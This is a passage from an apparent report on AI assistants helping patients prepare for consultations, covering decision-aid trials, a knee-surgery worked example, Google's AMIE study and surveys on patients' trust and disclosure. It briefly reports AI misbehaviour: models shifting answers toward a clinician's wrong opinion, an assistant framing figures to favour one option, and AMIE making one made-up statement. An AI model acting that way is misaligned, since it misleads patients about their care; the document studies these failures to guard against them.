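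Doctors often object that they have no time for shared decisions. In five trials with only 420 participants in total, visits were three minutes shorter on average when patients used a decision aid beforehand, but the true effect could be from almost eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer. Designers can tell doctors that preparation at home hasn't been shown to lengthen visits, but not that it saves time.

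The trials tested aids whose content researchers had fixed in advance. Their results don't necessarily apply to a chatbot that writes a new comparison for every user, because it may leave out an option or get a figure wrong. Where a good decision aid exists, an assistant would do better to take the user through it and answer her questions.

Stacey, Hawker and colleagues (2014) tested something close to a note for the doctor in *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report*. They randomised 142 Canadians who were waiting to see a surgeon about a knee replacement. Half received a 50-minute video and a booklet on their treatment options, then answered questions about their knowledge, values and preferred treatment. Their surgeons received these answers and the clinical findings on a single page. The other patients received the hospital's standard booklet,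 and their surgeons received only the clinical findings.

Patients with the decision aid scored 71% on a knowledge test, compared with 47% in the other group. Stacey and colleagues counted a decision as good if the patient was well informed and the choice matched their stated values. That was true of 56% of decisions with the aid and 25% without it. The wait for surgery was about 33 weeks in both groups. The trial can't show how much the surgeon's page contributed, because the same patients also had the video.

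Before they saw the surgeon, 30% of patients with the decision aid were unsure which option was best, compared with 14% of those without it. The patients with the aid went on to make better decisions, although an assistant's developer might see their greater uncertainty as a failure. Some patients without the aid probably felt sure because they knew less.

A question list is a simpler tool. *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations* (Brown, Butow and colleagues, 2001) studied 318 Australian cancer patients at their first visit to an oncologist. Half received a sheet of 17 common questions shortly before the visit and marked those they wanted to ask. The researchers also randomised the nine oncologists either to carry on as usual or to encourage questions and go through the sheet with the patient.

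Patients in all the groups asked about 11 questions per visit on average, but the sheet led them to ask about their prognosis more often, from roughly 0.8 questions per visit to 1.2. The doctor's response mattered more. The sheet lengthened visits and made patients more anxious if the oncologist didn't address it, but if the oncologist went through it, visits were shorter and patients were less anxious and remembered more. Only nine doctors took part, so some of this difference may reflect how those particular doctors talk to patients.

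Other trials of question lists have had mixed results. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, an Italian guideline, summarises a review that included 15 randomised trials with 2,330 patients. In four of the six trials that counted questions, the lists led patients to ask more. Anxiety rose straight after the visit in two trials but fell again within a week, and in two others it was lower a few weeks later. The guideline recommends giving patients a list and having the oncologist encourage its use. More elaborate help may add little. In *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, an earlier trial, a prompt sheet led patients to ask more questions, but coaching them as well had no further effect.

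An assistant can give the patient a list of questions but can't make the doctor look at it. The patient may have to bring it up herself, for instance by opening the appointment with "I've brought three questions. Could we start with those?"

### What reviews of AI have found

Research on AI in shared decision making is much less developed. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning* (Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 articles, selected from 1,009 found in a March 2024 search of three databases. It concludes that AI is promising for shared decision making but gives no overall estimate of its effect.

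Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* why no such estimate was possible. To pool results, reviewers need several studies that measured a similar outcome in a similar way, but the 39 publications were a mixture of trials, studies of predictive models, protocols, interviews and theoretical papers. One is the plan for a Taiwanese trial of a web tool for women choosing how to give birth after a caesarean, which has no results yet. Another discusses what robots and AI mean for the law on informed consent and involves no patients. The 39 also include other reviews, so pooling everything could have counted some studies twice.

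A second review, *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024), covers 26 studies of what patients and clinicians think of such tools. Di Palma and colleagues report that patients often found them useful and easy to understand, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, bias, and too much or too little treatment. Patients can usually judge whether an explanation is clear, but they are less able to notice when it omits a risk factor, so their approval is weak evidence that a tool improves decisions.

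The third review, by Yang and colleagues, is the most relevant to a note for the doctor. It covered 67 studies that used AI to measure or predict what patients value. Most of the tools were theoretical or early prototypes, and few helped patients think about their own priorities. The tools were built mainly to predict preferences for the benefit of clinicians or services.

The best trials are about knees. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) randomised 129 patients and found that an AI decision aid improved decision quality, shared decision making, satisfaction and knee function. A larger trial, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025), analysed 201 patients at a Texas clinic. All of them received educational material,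 and half also answered questions about their preferences and received a personal prediction of the benefits and risks of surgery, from a model trained on more than 700,000 knee replacements.

In the larger trial, patients with the full tool scored 84 out of 100 on decision quality, compared with 71 for the others. Their treatment matched their stated preference more often (91% versus 76%), and they had less regret after six to nine months. Visits took about as long in both groups, and both groups gave similar ratings for how far the decision was shared, unlike in the first trial.

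At six to nine months, the tool's users also rated their knees more than 20 points out of 100 better than the other group did. This is hard to explain, because the two groups had surgery at similar rates and their knees were similar at three months. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. Because the other group received only educational material, it is also unclear how much the AI contributed. The questions about preferences might have helped without any prediction. Di Palma and colleagues recommend that future trials compare AI tools with a well-designed decision aid that doesn't use AI.

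In both trials, the AI predicted the results of surgery and didn't hold a conversation. The trials support asking patients about their preferences and giving them personalized figures, but a chatbot that does this may not have the same effect.

### Surgery or physiotherapy for a painful knee

Consider a 66-year-old woman with severe arthritis in her right knee. Her GP has referred her to a surgeon, whom she will see a week from Thursday. She asks an assistant, "Should I have my knee replaced or try physio?"

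The assistant should ask about her life before it describes the treatments. The Texas tool asked patients how much lasting pain relief they wanted, whether they were ready to take time off to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. These are the right topics, but a conversation can draw out reasons that a rating scale misses. The assistant could ask which activity she most misses because of her knee, then what would make an operation or several months of exercises difficult for her. It should ask about both treatments, because a patient who has listed only the drawbacks of surgery will already be leaning away from it.

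She replies that she misses the 15-minute walk to her allotment and that the pain wakes her at night. Her husband has Parkinson's disease, and she helps him out of bed every morning. Her sister had a bad infection after a hip replacement. The patient tried exercises from a leaflet for two weeks but stopped because they hurt, and she has never seen a physiotherapist.

Next she needs to know what each option might do for her. Jayakumar and colleagues cite research showing that about 20% of patients get no meaningful improvement from a knee replacement. The table uses that estimate for improvement after surgery. Its other figures are invented to show the layout.

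| Out of 100 people | Knee replacement | Supervised physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better at follow-up | 80 | 50 |
| Not clearly better at follow-up | 20 | 50 |
| Serious medical problem in the first three months | 3 | 1 |
| No serious medical problem in the first three months | 97 | 99 |

The two columns describe the same outcomes over the same period, and each outcome appears as both a gain and a loss. The assistant should also tell her that she can still have the operation after trying physiotherapy, but can't undo a knee replacement. She can also carry on as she is for now and decide later.

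The assistant may find a figure for surgery but none for physiotherapy in people whose arthritis is as bad as hers. It should tell her so and suggest that she ask the surgeon. Taking a figure from a different study could mislead her, because people who choose physiotherapy may have milder arthritis to begin with.

The assistant doesn't need to pick a winner, but it shouldn't leave her with a pile of facts either. It can explain which answers would point each way:

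> "If someone could help your husband while you recover, and lasting pain relief matters more to you than avoiding an operation, surgery may suit you better. If nobody could, or you'd like to find out what a physiotherapist can do first, it may make sense to start with physiotherapy. I haven't seen your X-rays, and they could change this. You don't have to decide before Thursday, and you can ask the surgeon for a recommendation."

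It can then write a half-page note for her to check, correct and take along:

> On Thursday, I'd like to talk about surgery and physiotherapy for my right knee. I haven't decided. Most of all, I want to walk to my allotment (15 minutes) and sleep through the night. I help my husband out of bed every morning because he has Parkinson's. I'm also worried about infection, because my sister had a bad one after her hip replacement. I tried exercises from a leaflet for two weeks but stopped because they hurt. I haven't seen a physiotherapist. For someone with a knee like mine, how likely is each option to help, and what could go wrong? How long after an operation could I safely help my husband out of bed? If I try physiotherapy first, would waiting make an operation less likely to work? I wrote this with an AI assistant and checked it myself.

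The note mostly covers things the surgeon couldn't find in the record, such as her husband's illness. It leaves out her X-rays and full medical history because the surgeon should already have them. A pre-visit interview like those Google's AMIE system conducts is different because it gathers that history. Her line about the leaflet may also correct a mistake. A referral letter that says "exercises tried, no benefit" could make the surgeon think physiotherapy has failed, when the patient has never had any.

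She can't answer these questions at home. The surgeon needs her X-rays and examination to answer the first, and needs to know how she lifts her husband to answer the second. The answer to the third could settle the matter, because if waiting does no harm, she loses little by trying physiotherapy.

She may hesitate over the last line. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites a survey by the booking company Zocdoc in which 39% of patients feared their doctor would judge them for using AI. The line is still worth keeping, because the surgeon may want to ask what else the assistant told her.

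### How preparation goes wrong

An assistant can favour one option without stating anything false. Using the figures in the table, it could tell her that surgery cuts the chance of not getting better by 60% (from 50 in 100 to 20) and causes a serious problem in only two more people in 100. It could also tell her that surgery triples the risk of a serious problem and that half of patients get better without it. The first version gives the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms, and the second does the reverse. Developers can test for this by having the assistant describe the same figures to a user who seems keen on surgery and to one who seems afraid of it, then checking whether the framing changes.

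The assistant may also attribute values to the patient that she hasn't expressed. Suppose its first draft of the note includes "I want to stay independent". That sounds plausible for a woman of 66, but she never said it, and a surgeon might take it as a reason to operate. Every statement about what she wants should come from what she told the assistant, preferably in her own words. She should also see the draft before anyone else, with a direct question such as "Is anything here not quite what you meant?"

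Predicting her preferences from data is a more sophisticated version of the same mistake. To check whether patients' choices fitted their values, Stacey and colleagues used a formula based on three ratings from 1 to 10, for the importance of relieving pain (R), avoiding surgery (A) and returning to usual activities (U):

S = 0.387R − 0.611A + 0.193U − 0.338

Probability of choosing surgery = 1 / (1 + e^−S)

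If she rates these at 8, 6 and 9, S is 0.83 and the predicted probability is 70%. If she raises the rating for avoiding surgery from 6 to 8, perhaps after talking to her sister, the probability falls to 40% and the predicted choice changes. The formula is reasonable for comparing groups of patients in a trial. But if an assistant used it to tell her what she wants, the answer would depend on a two-point difference in one rating, and the formula doesn't account for her husband. Di Palma and colleagues argue that when the patient can speak for herself, a predicted preference should prompt a question rather than settle the decision.

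Preparation can also settle the decision too early. A confident chatbot might help her write, "I have researched my options and would like to go on the list for a knee replacement." The surgeon may then book the operation or start arguing against it, and either way no one is likely to ask who will help her husband. If she has a firm preference, the note should include it. She could write, "I'm leaning towards surgery because the pain wakes me every night. Is there anything about my knee that should change my mind?"

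Too much caution about sounding demanding is also a problem. *What would you recommend doctor?* notes that patients may hold back their preferences for fear that doctors will label them difficult. A note that omits all of the patient's preferences would make this worse.

Finally, the summary may be too long. A user who asks for "a summary for my surgeon" could receive three pages on her symptoms, the stages of arthritis and the history of joint replacement. A surgeon with 15 minutes will skim it and may miss the part about her husband. Brown's trial suggests that a sheet the doctor doesn't use may leave the patient more anxious than no sheet at all. The assistant should therefore limit the note to half a page and three questions, first cutting whatever is already in the record. If she has more questions, it should ask which three would most affect her choice and offer to keep the rest for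 later.

### Patients who want a recommendation

Many doctors would object that patients would rather hear the doctor's opinion than compare options. In *Applying Theory of Planned Behavior to Understand Physicians’ Shared Decision-Making With Patients*, a survey about respiratory infections in primary care, 64.5% of physicians said a barrier to shared decision making was that patients asked them to decide. About half thought such decisions were too complicated for patients.

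A recommendation can be part of a shared decision, although the objection treats the two as opposites. Elwyn and colleagues point out that patients may want to know about the options without taking full responsibility for the choice. In their 2025 primer, they advise clinicians to recommend an option if the patient asks, but only after learning about her perspective and circumstances. They contrast a 35-year-old researcher who has breast cancer and wants to preserve her fertility with a 77-year-old pensioner choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. The pensioner may prefer guidance and decline to decide, but his doctor still needs to know his hopes and fears to make a recommendation that suits him rather than an average patient.

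The note is therefore at least as useful to someone who wants a recommendation. A surgeon who knows only that the woman has severe arthritis may well recommend a knee replacement. If the surgeon also knows about her husband, they might suggest trying physiotherapy first, or scheduling the operation for a month when her daughter can stay. The woman could replace her third question with "What would you recommend for me, and why?"

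The objection partly applies to the assistant. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledge that some patients become anxious when they learn there are alternatives and worry that they will have to decide alone. A doctor can notice this and reassure them, but a user who learns about her options from the assistant may worry for two weeks before her appointment. When the assistant describes the options, it should tell her in the same message that the surgeon will help her choose.

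Some patients may also prefer to discuss their values with a person. Martini, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, surveyed 48 New Zealanders with diabetes in 2023. For reflecting on their circumstances, goals and values, 48% preferred a health professional and 19% preferred AI. For treatment decisions, the figures were 35% and 19%. The sample is small and the answers predate today's assistants, but they are a reason to ask few questions and let users skip them. For a patient who doesn't want to take part in the choice, the note can be two sentences: "I help my husband out of bed every morning. Please tell me what you'd recommend."

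## What happens when patients bring AI advice to the consultation

The woman with the painful knee plans to give her surgeon half a page she wrote with an AI assistant. How much it helps will depend partly on what the surgeon does with it. Researchers have only begun to study such consultations. The strongest study followed about 100 patients in Boston and had no comparison group. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys and interviews in which patients describe consultations that researchers did not observe.

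### A chatbot interview before the appointment

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* in October. Between April and November 2025, patients who had booked a prompt appointment for a new problem talked to AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. The clinician they were due to see then received the transcript and a summary.

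AMIE chose its questions based on the diagnoses it was considering and the facts it still lacked. Before giving any opinion, it summarised the patient's account and asked for corrections. It then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician, and answered questions until the patient wanted to stop. It also wrote a management plan, which only the researchers saw.

Patients in the Boston study all knew that the clinician would receive their whole conversation with the AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash at home decides how much of the conversation, if any, to repeat to her doctor. The study therefore provides little evidence about patients who have to choose whether to mention an AI.

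The patients were also easier to help than the general public. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. Each had a single complaint, spoke English as a first language and owned a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 went on to their appointment. They were younger than the practice's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

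Two of the 114 had to leave the study during the chat, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other for a mental health problem. In both cases, the clinic's records gave a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted to discuss. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that patients may tell an assistant the real reason for a visit before they tell the doctor. The assistant could then encourage them to raise it at the start of the appointment, since many people don't mention a difficult subject until they are about to leave.

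### What the supervisors added

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician was to stop the conversation if someone was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused the patient serious distress, the advice could do clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervisors never had to stop a conversation but stepped in with a remark three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it described the patient's past operation as upcoming. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a Live Well News article on the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six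 chats and noted one made-up statement.

A hundred conversations without a stop are encouraging, but they can't rule out a fairly common problem. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, 100 in a row would still pass without a stop about 5% of the time. At a 3% rate, a service with 1,000 conversations a day would need about 30 stops a day.

The remarks matter as much as the fact that no conversation was stopped. Two of the three described in the preprint concerned emergencies, where leaving something out can do the most harm, and a user at home has no physician on the line to add it. The study also couldn't show whether AMIE recognises a real emergency, because none of the patients needed emergency care. The patients knew that a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from testing AMIE with things they had read online, which can lead a model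 to give bad advice.

### The diagnoses

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's answers worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis or something very close to it in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and at the top in 55.

The 90% figure may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who was due to receive AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the clinician, the final diagnosis would be more likely to match it. AMIE's accuracy did tend to be higher in these cases, though it was still high in the 46 that a test had confirmed.

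AMIE's first suggestion was the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases, which may be the more useful figure for patients. In the other 43, a patient who remembered only that suggestion would have arrived with the wrong idea. An assistant that offers a list should make clear that the first item is a starting point and explain what would tell the possibilities apart. Telling a patient that "the doctor may press on your calf and ask about long journeys" prepares them better than naming a disease.

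Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which was which. They judged the diagnostic lists equally good in 67 of 98 cases. They preferred the clinician's management plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and had no preference in the other 47. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, which AMIE could not, and most of them also had AMIE's transcript. The comparison is therefore between AMIE alone and a clinician with AMIE's transcript. This is a good way to test a preparation tool, but it can't show what the clinicians would have done without the transcript.

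### What the clinicians gained

Clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. They found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 of the remaining 44 visits, somewhat unhelpful in four and somewhat harmful in one. In 25 of the 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

By these figures, clinicians reported a benefit in 75% of the visits in which they read the material and answered the survey, but in about a third of all 98 visits. Some of the others may have gone better too, but nobody recorded it.

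A practical problem explains some of the shortfall. AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, so study staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Some clinicians disliked reading the transcript separately from their usual preparation because it meant reviewing the same patient twice. Developers may gain more by getting a summary to the doctor five minutes before the appointment than by improving its wording.

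In interviews, the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients were enthusiastic. They compared the summaries to those of a third-year medical student. They said patients arrived with their thoughts in order, so they could check a history instead of taking it from scratch and had more time for advice. They also said they built rapport faster. By contrast, they said patients who had used other online tools brought in scattered information that didn't fit their own case.

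This is the study's most promising evidence for anyone who wants an assistant to reinforce a clinical relationship. It is also the kind most open to wishful thinking, because the clinicians knew which patients had used AMIE and there was no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's own account from March, that without a comparison group the study can't support numerical claims about AMIE's benefits over the usual way of working.

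### Google's claim about relationships

By October, Google was presenting the results more boldly. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, which goes beyond feasibility. Although "suggests" and "could" are cautious words, the claim still needs evidence about patients and their doctors, and much of what the study measured was about something else.

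| Evidence | Who gave it | What it was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude scale, completed three times | Patients | AI in general | More favourable after the chat, and still so after the visit |
| Ratings of empathy and rapport | Patients and physicians | The conversation with AMIE | Mostly favourable |
| Survey after the visit | Clinicians | Preparation for the visit | Helpful in 33 of 44 visits |
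| Interviews | 20 patients | The chat and, for some, the visit | Easier communication and more trust |
| Interviews | 10 clinicians | Visits with study patients | Faster rapport and more collaboration |

The attitude scale measures how useful and how worrying people find AI. A patient could come to like AI more while her trust in her doctor rose, fell or stayed the same. This scale is the easiest to misread, because a chart of "trust" that rises after patients use AMIE seems to show that their relationship with their doctor has improved.

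The ratings of rapport have a similar problem. One item asked how well the AI fostered a relationship with the patient, so a high score means that AMIE itself related well to her. An assistant could get full marks on this item and still leave the patient less inclined to see her doctor. Patients were less impressed than the physicians who read the transcripts, and fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

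The interviewed patients said that AMIE had made the later visit easier and increased trust. However, so many patients dropped out before their interviews that the researchers began interviewing patients straight after the chat, before they had seen the clinician. Those patients could only describe their hopes for the visit.

Patients also didn't necessarily see their own clinician. Everyone in the study had a regular doctor at the practice, but if that doctor was unavailable, they saw whoever had a free appointment. Brodeur and colleagues don't say how often this happened. It matters because a good summary probably helps most when the clinician doesn't know the patient. A GP who has known a patient for ten years already knows that the patient plays down her pain, and may gain little from reading it in a transcript. One friendly visit with another clinician also doesn't bring the benefits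 of a long relationship.

Google's claim is therefore a reasonable hypothesis based on a few dozen interviews. The study is more modest than the announcement and leaves open, for future research, how AI could be fitted into care to improve the relationship. It also cites earlier research in which patients talked to a language model before seeing a specialist. Consultations in that research became more efficient, and patients felt that their care was better coordinated. These results are useful, but a shorter consultation can improve or harm the relationship.

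### Trust in doctors among AI users in China

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) asked patients how much they trusted doctors. They interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms, then surveyed 546 others through an online panel in January 2026. Everyone in the survey had used AI for a health problem and seen a clinician in the previous six months.

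People who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also tended to take a more active part in consultations and to trust doctors more. On a five-point scale, each extra point for the AI's quality went with about 0.48 points more trust. Ding and Wang divided this into three parts:

- 0.69 × 0.15 ≈ 0.10 through agreement, because people who rated the AI highly more often said that it and their doctor had reached the same conclusion
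- 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13 through understanding, because they more often said that it had helped them follow the doctor's reasoning
- 0.25 that neither agreement nor understanding accounted for

In each product, the first number links the AI's quality to agreement or understanding, and the second links agreement or understanding to trust. The survey can't show that these links are causal because it measured everything at once. The influence could equally run the other way. A woman who trusts her doctor may well decide that a chatbot is good because it agrees with him.

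Another possible explanation is that some people rate everything generously, which would raise the scores for both AI and doctors. Ding and Wang also didn't adjust for age, education, income or illness, any of which could affect both scores. The AI conversation and the medical visit didn't have to concern the same problem.

The choice of respondents also limits what the survey can show about displacement. It excluded people who had asked an AI and then seen no clinician for six months, so it would have missed anyone whom AI had put off doctors altogether. All the respondents used AI, so the survey can't show whether AI users trust doctors more or less than other people do. Ding and Wang treat the results as associations and call for studies that follow patients over time.

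### Agreement, disagreement and a sore tooth

The interviews are more useful for understanding how AI advice enters a consultation, although two-thirds of the interviewees were 25 or younger. One patient with lasting stomach pain suspected a virus in the news. The AI and the doctor both gave the patient's recent diet as a likelier cause. Because the two agreed with each other and not with the patient, the patient accepted the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more.

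When the AI agreed with their doctor, patients often treated this as independent confirmation, but it is independent only if the AI answered before being told the doctor's opinion. Models' answers shift toward clinicians' opinions even when those opinions are wrong, so a user who types "my doctor says it's my diet, does that sound right?" may get the same diagnosis back and feel reassured whether or not it is correct.

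Helping patients understand their doctor's decisions seems a safer way to build trust. Consultations were short, and participants used AI afterwards to work out why the doctor had ordered a test or chosen a drug. For some, this ended the suspicion that the doctor was prescribing unnecessary treatment. An assistant can explain such decisions without claiming to check the diagnosis. It should still distinguish the reasons the patient remembers the doctor giving from the reasons doctors usually have, because patients can easily mistake a plausible guess for something their doctor said.

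Most disagreements were small, and participants dealt with them by asking questions or seeing another doctor. The exception involved a woman whose radiating pain could be shingles, according to the AI. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nobody found anything wrong with her breast. The woman trusted the first doctor less afterward.

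Her reaction is understandable, but the case doesn't show that the first doctor was careless. Shingles often hurts before the rash appears, and a doctor who can't see a rash has good reason to look for other causes. If the patient had gone back to her assistant, it could have told her that both explanations were reasonable at the time. It would have done harm if it had emphasized that its own explanation was right.

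In the best example of AI helping with a shared decision, a participant with gum disease woke with a severe toothache and asked an AI what to do. The AI mentioned that irrigation (washing out the infected area) might relieve the pain. The next day, the dentist recommended taking the tooth out. The participant was afraid of that and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed.

The AI suggested an option and the words to ask for it, and the dentist, who could see the tooth, decided whether it was sensible. Ding and Wang don't report what happened to the tooth, so we know from the story that the conversation was better, but not whether the treatment was.

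### Patients who don't mention the AI

Many of the interviewees hid their AI use from their doctors, presenting what they had learned as their own thoughts or as tentative questions. One feared being treated differently if the doctor saw AI use as a sign of mistrust. Patients in the Zocdoc survey also feared being judged for using AI, which suggests that the worry isn't limited to China.

In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, an online survey, 90 of 115 respondents (78%) had not discussed AI information with a health professional. They may have had reasons other than wanting to hide it. Some may not have had an appointment since, and some may have thought the information not worth the doctor's time, as 71 of the 115 were at least moderately concerned about its accuracy.

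The two studies differ on how clinicians respond when patients mention AI advice. The Chinese participants who told their doctors generally described constructive responses, with fuller explanations, and Ding and Wang conclude that patients may expect more resistance than they would meet. But in the rare-disease survey, 14 respondents found the professional supportive and nine found them sceptical, which is a large share even if the numbers are small. Scepticism can be well founded, and a doctor can doubt a chatbot's answer and still be kind to the patient who brought it.

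Patients who mention an AI have probably chosen doctors and moments that seemed safe, so their good experiences are not a reliable guide to what would happen if everyone mentioned it. An assistant that promised users their doctors would respond well would be wrong often enough to lose their trust.

Whether silence does any harm depends on what the patient leaves out. The dentist could answer a question about irrigation without knowing where it came from. But if the woman on ramipril stops her tablets on an assistant's advice and then asks her GP only whether a cough can last for weeks, the GP needs to know that she has stopped. Knowing that the idea came from a chatbot could help the GP understand what she may have misunderstood, but it is much less important than knowing that she is no longer taking the tablets.

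### How doctors respond

Doctors and patients had many of the same experiences when health information moved online. The research that Ding and Wang review found that patients who had read about their symptoms could arrive better prepared and more confident, or more anxious and confused. They too sometimes hid what they had read, because they feared challenging the doctor or using up a short appointment. One of the studies, from 2012, is titled "I need her to be a doctor", a quote from a British patient who had brought internet findings to a GP.

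That remark counters the idea that informed patients want to take over. In both the older research and the Chinese interviews, the trouble came less from the outside information than from doctors who dismissed the question or wouldn't explain. The Australian trial of question sheets for cancer patients is consistent with this, since the sheet eased patients' anxiety only when the oncologist went through it.

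A chatbot's answer is harder to respond to than a web page in one respect, because the doctor can see the answer on the patient's phone but usually not what the patient typed to get it. If she asked "Could this be a tumour?", the answer will be about tumours. The doctor may learn more from spending two minutes on her original question than ten on the answer, because the question shows the fear that brought her in.

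A relative who comes to the appointment raises fewer of these difficulties. The doctor can ask a daughter what she saw when her father fainted, notice that he falls silent when she speaks, and ask to talk to him alone. The doctor sees an assistant's influence only through the patient, who may not realise how much it has shaped her account. She may describe her pain as "radiating" because the assistant used the word, and the doctor may assume the description is her own.

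*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* gives an idea of what patients with a serious illness would like instead. Many of those interviewed pictured the patient and the person supporting them on one side, the physician on the other, and an AI tool that would inform both but have no vote. They wanted to go through its output with the doctor and to know how much it had influenced the doctor's decision. These were hopes for a system to help with transplant decisions, and actual consultations may go quite differently.

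Jeffries (2026), in *'That's what ChatGPT told me'*, reports that Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai are also adapting to patients who arrive with diagnoses and questions from AI. Doctors need no new technology to follow Navarro's advice and ask whether the patient has looked anything up. They could ask everyone, in the same tone they use to ask about allergies, so that patients who fear seeming distrustful don't have to raise the subject themselves.

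Doctors, too, have reasons not to mention that they use AI. In the Penn State experiment, participants trusted a simulated doctor less when the AI he had openly consulted disagreed with him. But if neither the doctor nor the patient mentions using AI, they may both have consulted similar models and mistake their agreement for two independent conclusions. If the doctor says "I checked this with an AI tool too, and here's why I agree with it," the patient can at least judge how much to rely on that agreement.

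### Helping users tell their doctor

An assistant can make disclosure easier by treating it as a normal part of preparing for an appointment. It shouldn't wait for the user to ask. When it suggests a question for the doctor, it can offer a sentence that mentions the source without presenting the AI as a rival. The woman on ramipril could say:

> "I've had a dry cough since I started ramipril. I asked an AI assistant, and it said the tablet might be the cause. Does that fit with what you know about me?"

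The cough comes first because the GP needs to hear what the patient noticed before anyone's explanation of it. Some supervisors in the Boston study worried that clinicians would settle too early on a diagnosis that AMIE had suggested. A written note should therefore separate the patient's observations from the assistant's ideas and record the observations in her words. If she said the cough "tickles", the note shouldn't change that to "a persistent non-productive cough".

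The note should begin with anything the patient has done because of the assistant's advice. If she stopped her ramipril on Sunday, the GP must know, even if she doesn't want to say why. Before writing the note, the assistant should ask her, "Have you stopped, started or changed anything since we talked?" She can report the change and ask her question without mentioning AI. The assistant should accept that choice, because a patient who feels forced to disclose her AI use may not bring the note at all.

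It should also prepare her for the GP to be dismissive, without predicting that this will happen. If the GP says that she shouldn't believe what she reads on the internet, she could reply, "That's fair. What do you think is causing it?" This avoids an argument about AI and brings the conversation back to her cough. If the GP explains why the assistant was wrong, she has got what she wanted from the visit.

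Some doctors will want to see more. The assistant can keep a short record of what the user asked, which facts she gave and what it suggested, and let her show it on her phone. If it can send a summary to the clinic, it should first show her exactly what it will send and who will read it. Confidentiality was one of the two points on which AMIE's patients were least convinced, even though they had already signed a consent form. The user should also remember the main points, because in more than a quarter of the surveys from Boston the clinician hadn't read what AMIE had sent.

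After the visit, the assistant should first ask what the doctor said, then whether anything was unclear. If it agrees with the doctor, it can say whether it had reached that view beforehand, because "I suggested this on Monday, before you saw your GP" means more than agreement after the visit. If the doctor rejected its suggestion for a good reason, it should say so plainly and drop the idea. For example, suppose the assistant suggested that ramipril was causing a user's cough, but her GP ruled this out because the cough began a month before she started the tablets. The GP has given her a better explanation than the one she arrived with.

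## Measuring whether an assistant strengthens or weakens the relationship

The woman on ramipril rings her surgery after her conversation with the assistant has ended, and the developer usually learns nothing more about her. Her chat log may look the same as that of a user who stopped taking her tablets and told nobody. An evaluator therefore needs evidence from outside the chat, gathered from users, clinics and pharmacies.

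### Signs that come in pairs

The same change to an assistant can strengthen some users' relationships with their doctors and weaken others'. Suppose firmer wording raises the share of users who take a concern to their doctor from 30% to 45%, but also raises the share who stop a treatment on their own from 2% to 6%. A team that measured only the first effect would call the change a success. Each measure of benefit therefore needs a corresponding measure of harm, taken in the same users.

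| Sign of reinforcement | Matching sign of displacement | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees the right kind of clinician by the deadline | A user who needed care gets it late or never | Appointment and hospital records |
| The user raises a question with the doctor | The user stops or changes a treatment and tells nobody | Survey after the visit, pharmacy refills |
| The user tells the doctor what the assistant suggested | The user hides it | Anonymous survey |
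| Trust holds after good care and falls after bad care | Trust falls whatever the care was like | Trust scale, plus an independent review of the care |

The denominator for the referral completion rate should be everyone the assistant told to seek care. Suppose it refers 1,000 people, 300 answer a follow-up message, and 240 of those say they went. The team could report that 80% completed the referral, but the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on what the other 700 did. Appointment records narrow that range if users agree to share them. To measure delay, the evaluator should count from the first message that mentioned the warning sign, even if the assistant didn't recognise it until a week later.

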